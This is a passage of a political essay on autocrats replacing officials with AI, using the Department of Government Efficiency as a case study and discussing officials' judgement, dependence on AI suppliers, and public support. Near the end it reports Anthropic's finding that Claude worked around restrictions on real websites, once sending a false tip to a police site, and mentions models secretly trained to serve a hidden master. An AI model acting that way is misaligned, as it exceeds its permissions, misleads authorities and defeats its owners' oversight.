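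Replacing officials with AI would appeal to rulers because capable subordinates can threaten them. A general who wins wars can also lead a coup, so autocrats often appoint loyal but mediocre officials and govern badly as a result. Chávez's missions had some of this trouble. An AI system that was both competent and obedient would remove the trade-off between competence and loyalty. It would also provide the replacements for officials that Mao lacked in 1967.

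AI could change a ruler's situation without replacing every official. If 500 people with AI can do the work of 50,000, the ruler can choose them more carefully and pay them much better. But each of them then matters more, so a dozen who change sides could do as much damage as a mutinous regiment.

Keeping people in the process is also a less reliable protection than it sounds. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six surveillance and policing systems in countries ranging from the United States to China in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, and found that human oversight could become meaningless when the people using a system did not follow the oversight procedures. Lian is right that henchmen can disobey, but a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen will not use that ability.

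### The Department of Government Efficiency

The United States provided a partial test in 2025. On 20 January, the first day of his second term, President Trump signed an order that turned the US Digital Service, a technology unit, into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The businessman Elon Musk led it unofficially for the first few months. Agencies had to set up DOGE teams and consult them about which contracts, grants and property leases to end.

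DOGE asked the public for help getting around the civil service. In November 2024, before it formally existed, it invited applicants on X to send in their CVs, and in February 2025 its X accounts asked for tips about waste, fraud and abuse. But it worked mainly through small teams inside the agencies. These resembled the work teams that China's leaders sent into villages and universities, except that the DOGE teams' main advantage was access to data. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, describe reports that the group ran sensitive government data through AI programs to find spending it could cut. According to a Wired headline of April 2025, DOGE also put a college student in charge of using AI to rewrite regulations.

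DOGE may also have used AI to monitor federal workers for hostility to Trump or Musk. ZME Science reports on a Reuters investigation into these allegations. The investigation drew on nearly 20 insiders and hundreds of pages of court documents. Such reports could frighten ordinary employees whether or not the reports were accurate, because they could not check.

Some of the resistance came from agencies run by Trump's own appointees. In February 2025 federal employees received an email with instructions to list five things they had done in the past week, and Musk wrote that he would treat failure to reply as a resignation. The FBI, the State Department and the Pentagon at first told their staff not to answer.

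Courts delayed DOGE more than they stopped it. A federal judge restricted its access to Social Security records in the spring, but the Supreme Court restored that access in June. DOGE staff entered the US Institute of Peace's building, and employees there later lost their jobs, on 28 March. PBS reports that one judge reversed the dismissals and another put them back into effect.

The results depend on which goal one measures.

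| | |
|---|---|
| Savings Musk set as a target | $2 trillion |
| Savings claimed on DOGE's website | About $215 billion |
| Estimated yearly saving from the smaller workforce | About $41 billion |
| Employees at 22 major agencies, December 2024 | 2.27 million |
| Employees at the same agencies, January 2026 | 2.01 million |

DOGE's own total is unreliable. Like Chávez's literacy teachers, DOGE was reporting on its own success. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that some of the estimates were wrong or lacked evidence. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) gives the example of 108 leases that DOGE listed as cuts although the government was already phasing them out when DOGE began.

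The workforce figures are much firmer. Columbia Gorge News reports GAO's count of nearly 378,000 departures and about 127,000 new hires. The $41 billion estimate, just over 2 percent of the federal deficit, comes from an economist at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government. Total spending did not fall. The Cato Institute explains that most federal money goes on transfers such as pensions, while 3.8 million civilian and military employees account for only about 8 percent of spending. Dismissing all of them would still have left Musk far short of his target, and only Congress can cut the large benefit programmes, as The Washington Times (2025) notes.

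DOGE was quite effective at removing officials but much less so at replacing their work. WTOP's *DOGE in review* quotes a commentator, Gerton, who said the consensus was that nothing in government worked better than it had in 2024. Gerton saw an opportunity to use data better after DOGE had removed old barriers to sharing it. DOGE was a temporary organisation and ended on 4 July 2026.

### What supporters and critics wanted

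Some of DOGE's supporters expected AI to do the dismissed officials' work. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi recall asking someone close to DOGE whether dismissing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at every kind of task, would arrive in 2026 and make most of those jobs unnecessary. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) also quotes Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan. Ball wrote in March 2025 that orders lose accuracy as they pass down a chain of managers, but that millions of AI agents could carry out a chief executive's order in unison. He linked this to the theory that the president should fully control the executive branch.

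This is the delegation problem again, considered only from the ruler's side. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post in Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, distinguishes this view from a reform programme that people on the left and centre-right support. Those reformers also complain about slow government, but they want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public, whereas DOGE's supporters wanted officials to respond to the president.

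Critics thought DOGE's use of AI was mainly about power. Tech Policy Press' *DOGE Is Using AI To Centralize Government Power* (2025) argues that Trump took over a movement that wanted technology to strengthen democracy and used it to weaken democracy instead. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) agrees that DOGE did more to consolidate power than to help the public, but says another administration could use the same technology well.

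Some critics also compared DOGE with the Cultural Revolution. The two are similar in that a leader protected young outsiders who distrusted experts and moved against officials far senior to them. But DOGE worked through access to computer systems and data, whereas the Red Guards used posters and physical violence. Unlike Chinese cadres, American officials could sue and look for work elsewhere. Trump also had no movement of millions to restrain afterwards, and could let DOGE expire on a date set in advance.

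### What officials know

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI can replace officials the way DOGE's supporters hoped. Every large institution simplifies the world to act on it. A census puts people into categories, and a price reduces a complicated good to one number. Language models do something similar with text, and in each case some information gets lost.

Engineers who train a model to do well on average trade some accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones, and the model may not flag a case as unusual. An official who meets a strange case may conclude that the policy needs a new interpretation, while software is more likely to force the case into an existing category. The same weakness affects how a model handles complaints, because it is good at finding the pattern in 10,000 letters but worse at noticing the one letter that describes a new problem.

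Their second argument is that someone has to choose what an optimiser maximises, and sometimes people don't agree on what that should be. During the Second World War, for example, the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. No formula could determine how many tractors a tank was worth, so officials had to make a political choice, and lower-level officials had to make smaller versions of it every week.

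The first argument is weaker. Models are improving, they can ask follow-up questions, and officials often don't use the judgement that Farrell and Shalizi credit them with. For example, the rule that denied Viktor Mostakov siege survivor status stood until he and others appealed to Putin. The second argument does not depend on how capable the model is, but human officials have no formula for weighing tractors against tanks either. They make a judgement that others may reject, and a model can do the same.

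The stronger argument for keeping officials is that they can resist a bad order. Jiang Weiqing resisted one in 1957, and the officials who doubted the sorcery stories in 1768 also resisted at first. A system that carried out orders perfectly would have produced more victims in both cases and given the ruler no reason to reconsider.

Farrell and Shalizi expect rulers and officials to keep trying to outmaneuver each other, but in new ways. They imagine officials asking a model how a national strategy applies to the manufacture of ball bearings, a subject on which senior leaders have written nothing. The model could give a plausible, detailed answer. But the answer might change with the wording of the question, so an official with his own plans could keep rewording it until he got an answer that allowed them. If leaders used AI to assess their subordinates, the subordinates could order their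 staff to write the documents the AI would read. Farrell and Shalizi tentatively predict that officials with AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect.

### Engineers, suppliers and models

AI also creates a delegation problem of its own, because the ruler depends on engineers to build and maintain the system but cannot judge their work. Gunitsky calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and later sold the throne. They decide which warnings reach the ruler and in what form. During a revolt, they could delay alerts by a few hours without anyone in the palace knowing why.

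Russia already treats IT specialists carefully. When they began leaving after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the government deferred their conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. It had to please all of them because it could not tell in advance which ones it would need.

Most governments cannot build the most advanced models and must rent them from foreign companies, which have their own interests and are subject to their own governments. Two American firms, OpenAI and Oracle, are to operate the large data centre central to the Emirates' AI plans. In June 2026 a US export order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A state that had replaced half its officials with those models would have suddenly lost access to them.

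Even the US government distrusts a supplier's influence over AI models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic Asks the Full Appeals Court to Rehear Its Pentagon Case* (2026). The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A month earlier, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

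Rulers have long needed people to cooperate in weapons and surveillance work. The company's conditions therefore had much the same effect as an official's refusal, except that a single refusal by the company would have covered every copy of the model.

The model may also do things that neither its maker nor its user intended. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating Unintended Model Actions in Our Evaluations and Internal Use*, that Claude had taken such actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

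An AI model's false tip to the police is a warning to any ruler who hopes to replace informers with software. Zhang Si's accuser in 1768 had a quarrel over bread, but an investigator would have found no motive behind the model's tip. Davidson and colleagues worry about a more deliberate version of the problem, in which someone secretly trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve its owner.

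A ruler who used AI in place of a million officials would have the advantage of fewer people to watch. But thousands of copies of one model can share a fault and fail together, whereas officials differ from one another, so when some fail, others usually carry on.

### A crowd and a private conversation

A popular mandate affects officials mainly through what they expect of one another. A minister who privately thinks the ruler is finished will probably still obey if he expects his colleagues to obey. The ruler therefore needs officials to see public support and to know that their colleagues have seen it too. Farrell and Shalizi cite Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2013), which explains public ceremonies as a way for everyone who attends to learn something and see everyone else learn it.

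Mao's 1966 rallies were very effective at making officials aware that their colleagues had seen them too. Film of the first rally was shown across the country, so no provincial secretary could think his colleagues had missed it.

Conversations with a chatbot are private, so even if ten million people told one that they adored the president, governors would not know unless the president's office announced it. The office could publish a total, as the organisers of Putin's direct line do, but officials would have to trust the count, and they know that a language model can write a million letters of support as easily as it can read them. They also know that a person who asks for a new boiler is not promising to defend the president.

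AI may still help rulers win real affection. Ebner describes leaders who use AI to manufacture charisma and replace trust in institutions with personal loyalty. But officials cannot easily observe affection that people feel separately at home. Farrell and Han's *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025) criticises research on using AI to aggregate opinions for its strong and often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. One such assumption would be that adding up private answers can do everything a visible public does.

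Governments can fake crowds too, by busing in state employees or giving them the day off, but a crowd is harder to control once it has gathered. On 21 December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a rally in Bucharest that his officials had organised, and people began to boo him on live television. He fled the next day. A friendly crowd is persuasive partly because it could have turned hostile in public, and a ruler who speaks to people one at a time through a machine does not take that risk.

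The ruler could make private support more credible by letting an independent body check the messages, but that body could also announce that support had collapsed. Or he could use AI to assemble a crowd. A system that had talked with 20 million people could probably identify the enthusiastic ones and invite each of them to a square near home. Officials would then see the support for themselves, and supporters would see how many others had come.
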